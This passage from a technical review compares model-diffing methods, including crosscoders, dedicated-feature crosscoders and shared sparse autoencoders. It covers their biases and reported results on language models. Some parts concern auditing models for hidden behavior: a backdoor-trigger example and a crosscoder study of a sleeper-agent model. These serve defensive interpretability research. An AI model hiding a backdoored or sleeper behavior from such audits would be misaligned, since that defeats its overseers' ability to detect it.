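| Concept | Direction in A | Direction in C | Lengths | A's share |
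|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| Question | (0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Backdoor trigger | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Both models fully represent whether a text is a question, but A's share is 0.41 because C uses a longer vector. A small departure from 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that one model represents a feature more fully than the other.

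Researchers also use different cutoffs for exclusivity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its score is above 0.95 or below 0.05, while Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 and 0.2 in their toy experiments. Minder and colleagues use a different formula, which divides the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A feature with lengths 5 and 1 scores 0.83 by the first formula and 0.90 by the second, so a cutoff chosen for one formula can't be applied directly to the other.

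Different widths can distort the measure further. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, instead of the Euclidean length. This causes no problem in its comparisons, where the models are versions of one Qwen model and have the same width. But a vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over $n$ coordinates has entries of size $1/\sqrt n$ and thus an L1 norm of $\sqrt n$. In two of the comparisons by Yu and colleagues, the student is 1,536 wide and the teacher 3,584. An evenly shared feature would have L1 norms of about 39 and 60, and the teacher's share would be 0.60 only because the teacher is wider.

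Yu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each norm by the square root of the model's width $n_m$. The share of model $m$ in feature $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\|d_i^m\|_1/\sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'}\|d_i^{m'}\|_1/\sqrt{n_{m'}}} .$$

With this correction, the two wider teachers had more than half of the total in only 42 and 30 of 32,768 features, respectively. The correction is exact only if the directions are spread about equally over the coordinates in both models.

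Whether the correction is needed also depends on how the researcher has scaled the activations. Yu and colleagues give every model the same total variance, so Euclidean lengths would already be comparable, and correcting them would wrongly lower the teacher's share to 0.40. Jiralerspong and Bricken use Euclidean lengths and give both models the same median activation length, so they don't need the correction. A researcher who standardizes every coordinate to variance 1 needs it even for Euclidean lengths, because the wider model then has longer activations.

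### Why the loss favors shared features

Suppose a feature lowers the squared error by $g$ and adds $p$ to the penalty in each model that uses it. An exclusive feature then has a net benefit of $g-p$, and a shared one has $2(g-p)$. With unlimited dictionary entries, a crosscoder would learn both whenever $g$ exceeds $p$. But real dictionaries are too small for everything the models represent, so a concept that only one model has needs about twice the net benefit in that model to get an entry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give this explanation for the bias toward shared features.

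BatchTopK still favors shared features, because it limits the number of active features and a shared feature takes up one slot while reducing the reconstruction error for both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that when a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned version share a fixed number of slots, the slots consistently go to shared features.

The scoring rule can add to the problem. Suppose that on some token an exclusive feature would correctly add a vector of length 3 to A's reconstruction, and a shared feature would correctly add a vector of length 2 to each model's reconstruction. If these vectors don't overlap with anything else, the exclusive feature lowers the total squared error by 9 and the shared feature lowers it by 8. But their scores are 3 and 4, so if only one slot is left, the shared feature gets it.

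### Dense exclusive features and the designated shared remedy

Competition also affects what the exclusive features look like. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version and found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. An exclusive feature that covers several concepts reduces the error on more tokens, which helps it compete.

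A toy model supports this explanation. With 450 true concepts and room for 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features fired equally often. With 700 concepts and room for 1,024 features, the exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones, so the effect can begin while the dictionary still has more features than there are concepts.

The number of exclusive features was also nearly the same in both models, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. The basic toy model didn't reproduce this symmetry. The symmetry did appear in a version where both models had every concept but didn't always activate it on the same inputs. When the models rarely activated a concept on the same inputs, the dictionary learned two exclusive features for it, one for each model. This possibility matters for auditing because a feature may look exclusive when the models differ only in when they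 use a concept.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared. These features have the same decoder direction in both models, and their penalty is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive features then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most were interpretable. When they compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the agent's known behavior. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* also uses this method, designating 6% of its features as shared, but it separates shared from exclusive features by fitting a mixture of bell curves instead of choosing fixed cutoffs.

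### Two artifacts of the sparsity penalty

A model can have a concept even when its decoder length for that concept is zero. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a real but small direction. Suppose that whenever a feature fires at strength 1, its concept adds a vector of length 1 to A's activation and one of length 0.15 to B's. For a true length $c$, training minimizes $(c-\ell)^2+\lambda \ell$ over the decoder length $\ell$, which gives $\ell=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, the decoder lengths are 0.8 in A and 0 in B. A's share of the total length is then 1 instead of 0.87, and the concept's contribution to B becomes part of the reconstruction error.

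In latent decoupling, other features reconstruct the concept in B. The simplest case is a concept that both models store with length 1. One shared feature adds a penalty of $2\lambda z$. A pair of exclusive features that always fire together adds the same penalty, $\lambda z+\lambda z$, so only the limited number of dictionary entries favors the single feature.

Minder and colleagues tested for both shrinkage and decoupling in a comparison of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version. A crosscoder trained with the penalty classed 3,176 features as chat-only. For each feature, they took its direction in the chat model and found the multiple of it that best fit the base model's reconstruction error and, separately, the multiple that best fit the reconstruction. A large multiple for the error indicates shrinkage, and a large multiple for the reconstruction indicates decoupling. By this test, which they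 call Latent Scaling, most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model.

A BatchTopK crosscoder did much better, and most of its chat-only features passed. It doesn't penalize decoder lengths, so it can keep small directions. It also discourages duplicates, because two exclusive features use two slots where a shared feature would use one. Its length-based measure correlated with the two Latent Scaling ratios at 0.87 and 0.73, so relative lengths were a reasonable guide.

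### What carries over to different architectures

All of these experiments compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. The two artifacts should also appear when the models have different architectures, because the algebra behind them doesn't require the models to share coordinates. The case for BatchTopK still applies for the same reason. The artifacts may even be more common in this setting, because models with different architectures probably differ more in how strongly they store the same concept.

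Competition for dictionary entries doesn't depend on architecture either, so dense and confusing exclusive features are a risk in any comparison. They aren't inevitable, though. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), only one of the two models had exclusive features that fired more often than the shared ones. The symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found between their two models is the result least certain to carry over. They suspect that it comes from their particular models or training setup, and an outside replication didn't find it.

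Some of the tools don't carry over at all. A designated shared feature can't have the same direction in models with different widths, and even at equal widths the coordinates have unrelated meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention tying only the lengths of the two directions, which would still be possible. Latent Scaling fails for the same reason, since it looks for A's direction in B's activations. A natural replacement is to fit a new direction in B. If $e_t$ is B's reconstruction error on token $t$, the best direction for feature $i$ is

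$$v_i=\frac{\sum_t z_{i,t}\,e_t}{\sum_t z_{i,t}^2} .$$

If adding $z_{i,t}v_i$ clearly lowers B's error on new text, the crosscoder missed a trace of the feature in B. Repeating the test with B's reconstruction in place of $e_t$ checks for decoupling. Some of the apparent trace will come from other concepts that often occur in the same texts, so the result needs to be compared with results for ordinary shared features.

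### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken address the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the features in advance into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. The encoder and decoder weights that would connect a feature in $I_A$ to model B are fixed at zero, and vice versa. Leaving out the offsets, the loss is

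$$\mathcal L=\Big\|h_A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! z_i d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|h_B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! z_i d_i^B\Big\|^2+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} .$$

The last term is the one that revives dead features, and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.03.

B's error doesn't depend on the features in $I_A$, so it contributes no gradient to their weights. In a standard crosscoder, an exclusive feature can gradually become shared whenever a small direction in B would lower B's error. The partition also solves the joint-strength problem for exclusive features, because the strength of a feature in $I_A$ depends only on A's activation.

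In the main experiments, the dictionary has 131,072 features. Each model has 5% of them (6,554) to itself, and the other 117,964 are shared. BatchTopK keeps $k=200$ features per token on average. Training starts with $k=1{,}000$ and lowers it to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps, to give features time to form. Each step uses 2,048 pairs of activations, so training goes through the 100 million pairs about twice. The researchers describe a single limit of 200 for the whole dictionary, so exclusive features presumably still compete with shared ones to be active, even though their places in the dictionary are reserved.

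The relative decoder norm can't validate the result, because it is exactly 1 by design for every feature in $I_A$, whether or not B has the concept. A feature in the shared set can still have decoder vectors of very different lengths for the two models, so an auditor should check the shared set too.

### A toy world with known answers

To measure how many exclusive concepts a crosscoder finds, Jiralerspong and Bricken built a toy setup in which they know every concept. It has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each model has 51 exclusive concepts (2.5%), and the two models share the rest. An activation is the sum of the concepts present, each with a random strength, plus a little noise. To imitate a different architecture, they pass each concept's direction through a random affine transformation before adding it to model B's activation. They count a concept as recovered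 if some feature's direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it.

They trained standard crosscoders, crosscoders with designated shared features, and DFCs on 800 million pairs, with five random seeds each. The DFC recovered the most exclusive concepts, and its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably true for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was much shorter in the DFC.

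The DFC usually had a higher false-positive rate as well. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is acceptable in an audit, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm that later tests can filter out. That is reasonable as long as the list of exclusive features stays short enough to test.

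The comparison with designated shared features is less informative because the researchers kept the original rule that these features have the same direction in both models. The random transformation gives every shared concept a different direction in B, so a feature with a single direction can't fit both models. Requiring only the lengths to match would have made the comparison fairer.

The toy world is also easier than reality. Every concept is a single direction, and B's directions are nearly a linear transformation of A's, because the matrix produces vectors with a typical length of 8 and the offset adds one of only about 1.6. More importantly, a shared concept is always present in both models on the same inputs with the same strength. In Anthropic's toy model, concepts that the two models used on slightly different inputs became pairs of exclusive features, but this toy world has no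 such concepts. The false-positive rate between real models could therefore be considerably higher.

### Reconstruction on Llama and Qwen

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the partition did not measurably worsen the results. The standard crosscoder and the DFC both explained 81.7% of the variance. Dead features made up 5.6% of the dictionary in the standard crosscoder and 5.0% in the DFC, and automatic explanations predicted where features fire with about 88% accuracy in both. Because the activations can be reconstructed just as well with 13,108 reserved features as with none, good reconstruction is not evidence that the reserved features are really exclusive.

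The standard crosscoder had no strictly exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the 500 features with the most extreme relative decoder norms on each side. The mean was 0.888 on the Llama side, or a direction about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen, and 0.165 on the Qwen side, or about five times as long in Qwen. Most of these features would probably count as exclusive with a cutoff of 0.8, but the average one would not with a cutoff of 0.95.

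The remaining short direction isn't good evidence that the other model has the concept. Under BatchTopK, a feature gets whatever direction in Qwen best reduces Qwen's error. If a feature is truly exclusive to Llama and fires mostly on political texts, it will still get a small direction in Qwen that points toward politics in general, because Qwen's activations on those texts also have something in common. The DFC forcibly removes these small directions. Its features also scored better on the paper's independent measure of exclusivity, which relies on steering.

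Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked that the shared features match across the two models. They took a sycophancy direction found in Llama without the crosscoder and picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of these ten features, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average produced much the same flattery as the original direction did in Llama. No single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with the original direction, so the test didn't just look up an existing sycophancy feature. The result is good evidence for the shared part of the dictionary, but it doesn't test the exclusive parts.

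### Do the reserved sections hold real differences?

Nobody knows in advance how many exclusive concepts two models have, so researchers set the size of the partition by hand. A partition that is too small leaves out some differences. DFCs with partitions of 1% or 3% per model missed some of the narrower features that the 5% version found. If the partition is too large, the surplus entries must stay inactive, duplicate each other or represent something that isn't exclusive.

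Most of the reserved features don't die. About 6,550 features (5.0%) in the Llama–Qwen DFC are dead, so even if all of them were in the reserved sections, half of the reserved entries would still be in use. The auxiliary loss helps keep features in use by reviving dead ones.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) trained a DFC on two vision models, DINO and CLIP. Its entries were small groups of directions, called blocks. Each model had 2,048 of the 8,192 blocks reserved for it, and only one block died. The paper then matched these blocks to dictionaries trained on each model alone. Of the blocks in the DINO dictionary that found a match, 73% matched blocks reserved for DINO. For CLIP, 33% matched its reserved blocks and 62% matched shared ones. But when the paper matched separately trained DINO and CLIP dictionaries directly to each other, truly private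 blocks were rare. DINO's section therefore probably filled up with many concepts that CLIP also has. Each reserved section was a quarter of the dictionary, much more than 5%, but it filled for the same reason.

The opposite worry is that a real difference between the models may not stay in the section reserved for it. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues tested this in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (June 2026). They used 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. They concluded that the section reserved for the trained model acts as a filter, concentrating the most distinctive part of the difference in tool use and leaving the rest in shared features, rather than as a sink that holds the whole difference.

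Shportko and colleagues penalized the exclusive features in half of the DFCs. They then replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and counted correct tool choices on 100 prompts. Oddly, reconstruction alone raised the score from 19% to about 50% on average. The penalty reduced this gain from 34.8 to 25.8 points for DFCs with 5% partitions, and from 35.2 to 32.0 for those with 10%. They infer that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared features, where it was less useful.

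The full results make this argument look weak. Among the 18 pairs of DFCs that differ only in the penalty, the gain was smaller with the penalty in 11 and larger in 7. The average drop was 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3. At 10%, the whole drop comes from one pair, which fell from 64 to 25, and without that pair the penalty would seem to help.

Better evidence comes from the base model, which never chose a correct tool on its own. Its score rose to an average of 6.1% when a DFC reconstructed its activations, even though the DFC can't use the trained model's exclusive features to do so. The shared features must therefore contain some of what matters for choosing tools. The standard crosscoders raised the score to 8.9%, but the difference from the DFC was not statistically significant.

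The DFC concentrated the difference in fewer features. Steering with one exclusive feature raised correct tool choices by 65 points, while the standard crosscoder took 33 features to reach its best result of 70 points. This comparison slightly overstates the DFC's advantage, because the standard crosscoder already reached 57.5 points with two features. Each result is also based on only 40 prompts. The two designs had the same training error, as they did on Llama and Qwen.

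All of this comes from one model and its fine-tuned version. If two models have different architectures, a difference in their behavior could involve even more shared features that they use in different ways. So an exclusive section that looks empty would not show that the two models behave alike.

Two checks would help to interpret a full reserved section. The first is to correlate the strengths of A's exclusive features with those of B's on the paired text, because a concept that both models have can appear as a pair of exclusive features, one in each model's section. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw such pairs in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. The second is to train a DFC on a model and a copy of it with randomly rotated activations. These have no real differences, so every interpretable feature in the reserved sections is a false positive, and the number of false positives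 is a baseline for comparing two different models.

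## Building a shared feature space for many models

Comparing ten models pair by pair takes 45 crosscoders. Feature 300 in one crosscoder is unrelated to feature 300 in another, so researchers have to interpret each dictionary separately. Several newer methods map each model into a common space once, so adding an eleventh model takes one new mapping instead of ten new crosscoders. These methods are mostly designed to let researchers reuse probes and feature descriptions across models, and training for that goal can make it harder to find differences between the models.

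### USAE and SPARC

The first dictionaries of this kind were for vision models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder around one common list of features. At each training step of a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), one randomly chosen model $i$ encodes its activation into a list of strengths $z_i$. Every model's decoder $D_j$ then has to rebuild that model's own activation from this list, which gives the loss

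$$\sum_j \|h_j - D_j z_i\| .$$

Each encoder works alone, so a researcher can later read one model without running the others.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 features on three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. To measure how evenly the models use a feature, they computed its firing entropy. If $p_m$ is the share of the feature's firings that come from model $m$, the entropy is $-\sum_m p_m\log p_m$ divided by the logarithm of the number of models. It is 1 when the feature fires equally often in all models and 0 when it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. A feature that fires equally often in two of the three models and never in the third would score 0.63.

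A feature can fire equally often in all three models but on different images. On average, only 27% to 34% of a feature's firings in one model coincided with firings in both of the others.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) selects the same features for every model. It adds up the encoder outputs of all the models, takes the $k$ features with the highest totals, and sets every other feature to zero in every model. Each model keeps its own strengths for the selected features. A second loss term, cross-reconstruction, also trains each decoder to rebuild its model's activation from the other models' strengths.

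They tested the design on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, with the text encoder reading the captions. For each feature and encoder, they collected the labels of the 50 images on which the feature was strongest, then measured how much these labels overlapped between encoders.

| Who selects the features | Cross-reconstruction | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All encoders jointly | yes | 0.80 |
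| All encoders jointly | no | 0.73 |
| Each encoder separately | yes | 0.26 |
| Each encoder separately | no | 0.17 |
| USAE | – | 0.22 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the improvement, and part of that improvement follows from the selection rule itself. A feature can be strong in DINO only on images for which all the encoders together selected it, so the 50 top images of different encoders come from the same limited pool. Joint selection also reduced the variance explained. When cross-reconstruction was used both with and without joint selection, adding joint selection lowered the variance explained from 0.73 to 0.66 in CLIP's image encoder and from 0.87 to 0.73 in its text encoder.

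### How SharedSAE chooses features

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues released in September 2026, brings these ideas to language models with different tokenizers. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on each token. For every set of paired activations, training goes through these steps:

1. Each model's encoder computes non-negative strengths $a_m$ for all features.
2. Each model votes with its strengths divided by their length. The 128 features with the highest totals in $\sum_m a_m/\|a_m\|$ become the selected set for all models.
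3. In a random half of the training steps, one model chosen at random replaces this vote and selects its own 128 strongest features for everyone.
4. Each decoder rebuilds its model's activation from that model's strengths on the selected features.
5. Each decoder also rebuilds its model's activation from every other model's strengths, rescaled to the length of its own model's strengths.

Leaving out a term that revives dead features, the loss for $N$ models is

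$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_m \frac{\|h_m-\hat h_m\|^2}{\|h_m\|^2}+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq n}\frac{\|h_n-\hat h_{m\to n}\|^2}{\|h_n\|^2},$$

where $\hat h_{m\to n}$ is the reconstruction of model $n$ from the strengths of model $m$.

Suppose two models share three features, only two of which can be active. Model A has strengths (30, 40, 0) and model B has (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding the raw strengths gives (30, 40.6, 0.8), so the first two features are selected and B has no influence on the choice. Dividing each model's strengths by their vector length changes A's to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves B's unchanged. The totals are then (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second and third features are selected. The first feature is now inactive in both models, even though it accounts for 36% of A's squared strength.

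Step 3 lets a researcher analyze one model on its own after training. In a smaller early run without this step, the dictionary explained 15.5% of Gemma's variance when Gemma alone was used to select the features. With the step, it explained 72.7%.

The four models share a numbering of features but no weights, so SharedSAE has 478 million parameters, the same as four separate SAEs of this size. Training pushes each feature number toward the same meaning in every model. This saves work later, when one description of a feature can apply to several models.

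### Results on four language models

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They also trained a dedicated SAE for each model and reran the older designs on the same text, with the same dictionary size and number of active features. They used the released code for SPARC and wrote their own version of USAE. The table gives means over the four models. Each model selects its own features, except in the crosscoder, which doesn't have that option. For the last two columns, they replaced the model's activation with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is 1 if the next-token loss stays the same and 0 if the reconstruction does no better than the mean activation. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictions shift, so lower is better.

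| | FVE | Loss recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | 0.869 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that the dedicated SAEs explain. KL divergence, a stricter measure, shows a larger loss, especially for Qwen, where it rises from 0.186 to 0.309. Much of the poor average performance of SPARC and the crosscoder comes from Gemma alone. They explain about 25% and 23% of Gemma's variance, compared with roughly 70% for the other models, so the means make these designs look worse than they generally are.

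A shared dictionary can also translate between models. When all four models vote, applying another model's decoder to one model's feature strengths explains 74.9% of the second model's variance on average, compared with 79.9% when the strengths come from the second model itself. Ognev and colleagues compared an earlier version of the dictionary with ridge maps fitted on 1.7 million positions. The dictionary explained 72.6% of the variance and the ridge maps 61.0%. The dictionary explained more for all twelve ordered pairs of models, by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points.

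This comparison probably favors the dictionary, because a ridge map uses only the source model's activation. For the 74.9% figure, the target model helped select the features, and the rescaling used the length of the target's own strengths. The comparison with ridge maps presumably used the same procedure. In the smaller early run, replacing that length with a learned constant lowered the variance explained across models from 60.2% to 54.5%.

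Another test replaced the target model's activation with one computed from a different model. That model alone selected the features, and the target's decoder converted its feature strengths, with a fixed scale, into the replacement activation. This recovered 94% of the target's loss on average, compared with 95% to 97% using the target's own strengths, and the KL divergence about doubled. The translation therefore works, but its advantage over an affine map remains uncertain until the ridge maps are tested the same way.

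### Attaching a new model to the frozen dictionary

To attach another model, Ognev and colleagues freeze all existing encoders and decoders and train only a new pair. The original models select the features in half of the training steps, and the new model alone selects them in the other half. Training takes under an hour on one GPU for a model of this size. They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the fourth. When the attached model selected its own features, it kept on average 97.9% of the variance that its dedicated SAE explains.

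Qwen3.5-2B is a harder case because three of every four blocks use linear attention, which none of the original models use. It reached 97.2% of its dedicated SAE's performance. When features were selected using the original models throughout training, the dictionary explained only 34.9% of Qwen3.5's variance if features were afterward selected using Qwen3.5 alone. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B slightly exceeded their dedicated SAEs (100.6% and 101.0%).

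Two simpler methods did worse. Mapping Qwen3.5's activations linearly into Qwen3's and then using Qwen3's encoder and decoder kept 67.0%. Training only a new decoder on the original models' strengths kept 88.1%.

Good reconstruction can be misleading when diffing models. The instruction-tuned Llama fits perfectly into a dictionary trained only on base models, yet instruction tuning must have changed something. The test text was educational web pages, where chat behavior hardly appears. A new model's encoder and decoder could also give an existing feature number a different meaning. Ognev and colleagues checked for this by correlating feature strengths across models. The median correlation between Qwen3.5 and the original models was 0.784, the same as when the dictionary was trained on all five models together. But a median doesn't rule out that some features changed meaning.

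### The Universal Activation Bus

The Universal Activation Bus, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, puts the models into a dense shared space of 3,072 dimensions first and leaves the dictionary for later. Each model has one adapter pair, a matrix $A_m$ into the space and a matrix $B_m$ out of it. With $N_m$ for the whitening step described earlier, the encoder and decoder are

$$E_m(h)=\Phi_{\text{in}}(A_mN_m(h)),\qquad D_m(u)=N_m^{-1}(B_m\Phi_{\text{out}}(u)) .$$

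All models share the small networks $\Phi_{\text{in}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{out}}$. Computing $D_n(E_m(h_m))$ translates an activation from model $m$ to model $n$, so no pair of models needs its own map. The training loss penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activation from its own point in the shared space and from the other models' points. A contrastive term pulls together the points that two models assign to the same text and pushes apart the points for different texts.

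Kim and colleagues built the space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and later added OLMo-2-7B. All five had passed the compatibility screen described earlier, so the results don't show how the method would work on the models that failed it. To add a model, the researchers train only its two matrices, so that its points land on the average of the original models' points and its activations can still be recovered.

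Kim and colleagues tested retrieval among 3,600 texts. On held-out text of the kind used in training, one model's point for a text was closest to the other model's point for the same text at least 99.6% of the time. On texts about nine behaviors and topics, such as refusal, sycophancy and mathematics, this fell to between 61% and 79%, though the right text was among the ten closest 80% to 91% of the time. They attribute the drop to the many similar texts within each group. Unfamiliar text may also fit the space less well, and the retrieval scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

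As with the ridge maps, retrieval can be nearly perfect even when much of the information is lost. Qwen3-14B retrieved the right text at least 99.9% of the time on familiar text, but mapping into the shared space and back preserved only 59% of its variance and 73% of OLMo's. Both models are wider than the shared space, which probably accounts for some of the loss. Tools that read the shared space can't show anything a single model represents in the missing part.

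Kim and colleagues then trained one SAE, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, on points from the four original models. On the same text, two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active features, a Jaccard overlap (features active in both models divided by features active in either) of about 0.6. OLMo's overlap with the others was just as high, although the SAE had never trained on OLMo's points.

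Kim and colleagues also compared the inputs that activate a feature most in different models. Across 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.569, so for sets of equal size about 73% of the top inputs were the same. Their two illustrated features, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, have overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82. They say they chose both from the high-overlap group.

Replacing a model's activations with this SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for SAEs trained directly on each model. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94% to 99% of the usefulness of the separate SAEs. Almost any reconstruction would score well on this measure, because its baseline sets all the activations to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7 nats.

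### Same description, different effect

Features that fire on the same text need not have the same effect, and the evidence for shared effects is much weaker.

Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features and then scored the descriptions with FADE, an automatic evaluation method. Only 17% of the descriptions reached a clarity of at least 0.9 in any model. Those descriptions had a mean clarity of 0.85 over all four models, but this includes the model in which they reached 0.9, so the mean for the others is somewhat lower. In a separate test, the researchers described 90 features from each model's top examples without looking at the other models. For 88 features, all four descriptions named the same concept. This agreement is impressive, but they had picked most of the candidate features partly for high correlation between models.

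The features' effects agree less across models. Ognev and colleagues correlated two existing scores between models: how well a feature reflects the input (mean correlation 0.52) and how strongly it shapes the output (0.48). These moderate correlations are only weak evidence that the effects are the same, since two features could have equally strong effects on unrelated words.

In a more direct test of the features' effects, the researchers added each feature's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher, because this comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen, which counts as no overlap.

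They also steered with 12 of the shared features. Steering at a feature's typical strong activation raised the share of texts containing its concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while random features changed the share by at most 4 points. Features for topics such as religion or war reporting often worked in several models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as month names, did not work in any. A shared token-detecting feature is good evidence that two models detect the same token, but not that they use that information in the same way.

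Kim and colleagues found a similar split when they translated one model's activation halfway through and let another model's upper layers finish the prediction. The next token matched the receiving model's own prediction in 72% to 88% of cases, and matched the source model's prediction about as often as the two models normally agree. When they asked for the model's name, Qwen still identified itself as Qwen after receiving an activation from Llama. The receiving model has a large advantage in this test because it keeps all its other activations. Still, a translation can evidently succeed without carrying over what is distinctive about the source model.

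### How much agreement is built in

If every model has to use the same selected features, the features' strengths will correlate somewhat across models, regardless of how similar the models are. Ognev and colleagues raise this objection themselves. When all models voted on which features to select, the median correlation between two models' strengths for the same feature was 0.94 in SPARC and 0.90 in SharedSAE. When each model selected features alone, it was 0.00 in SPARC and 0.79 in SharedSAE.

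SPARC's median of zero overstates the disagreement between its four models. When features were selected separately for each model, all four shared 49 of 128 features per token, compared with 59 in SharedSAE. Gemma used only 7,719 SPARC features, while OLMo used 31,097, and the pairs without Gemma agreed well only on frequent features. Thousands of rare features pull the median down to zero. Still, the difference between the joint and separate results shows how much joint selection can inflate a correlation.

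They support this objection with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' argument about the advantage of shared features, covered in the previous section, and with a broader critique of similarity between models. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. For each model, they located the first layer at which a probe could tell whether the answer would be correct. The mean CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their inputs similarly but reason differently. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison.

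They also report that untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A high similarity score may therefore come from the architecture and the text rather than anything the models have learned.

Usama and Chang's critique concerns similarity measures, and they didn't study jointly trained dictionaries. The untrained baseline is the most useful part of their critique for evaluating such dictionaries. Training a SharedSAE on networks with random weights would show how much agreement the objective can produce when the models have learned nothing.

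Ognev and colleagues reply that training never directly optimizes the meaning of the features, and that the agreement survives when each model selects alone. They also ran several controls:

- Shuffling the pairing of features among those used about equally often brought the correlation to about zero and the agreement on selected features to about 3 of 128.
- When each model selected alone, the 50 positions with the highest strengths overlapped by a median of 31.5 between two models, compared with 13.5 for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards.
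- Freely fitted maps between two models' strengths predicted no better than simply pairing features with the same number.
- The arrangement of decoder directions, which doesn't depend on the selection, scored 0.34 on SVCCA, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

These controls establish that the agreement isn't accidental, but most of them can't show that it comes from the models, because shuffling the features would also destroy agreement that training had forced. The decoder test is the most independent of the four and gives the weakest result. Attaching new models shows that a model can use a dictionary it had no part in shaping. This test is meant to rule out forced agreement, but the new encoder also trains on features that the original models selected, so some pressure to agree remains.

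An ablation comes closer to measuring how much of the agreement is built in by training. In the smaller early run, removing the cross-reconstruction loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and the overlap in top positions from 20 of 50 to 10. The dictionary reconstructed each model's own activations almost equally well with or without that loss. The amount of agreement therefore depends partly on the designer's choices, and reconstruction quality doesn't show which amount is right.

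### Differences that a shared space can hide

SharedSAE makes it hard to retain a feature that is exclusive to one model. A feature with a normalized vote of 0.1 from each of the four models has a total of 0.4, so it ranks above an exclusive feature with a vote of 0.3. When selection uses only one model's votes, its exclusive feature can be selected, but cross-reconstruction then penalizes that selection. Every decoder direction has length one in every model, so a feature active only in Llama still adds a vector when Qwen is reconstructed from Llama's strengths, even if Qwen has nothing to match it. The fixed lengths also mean that the relative decoder norm is always 0.5 and can't identify exclusive features.

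Ognev and colleagues looked for features exclusive to one model. Among the features that mostly one model selected, they examined 66 that either hardly correlated in strength with those of the other models or never appeared under the joint vote. They then compared the encoders' raw responses, without any selection. Forty-one features were shared, and one had a weak response in another model. The remaining 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were exclusive, and 21 of them belonged to Gemma.

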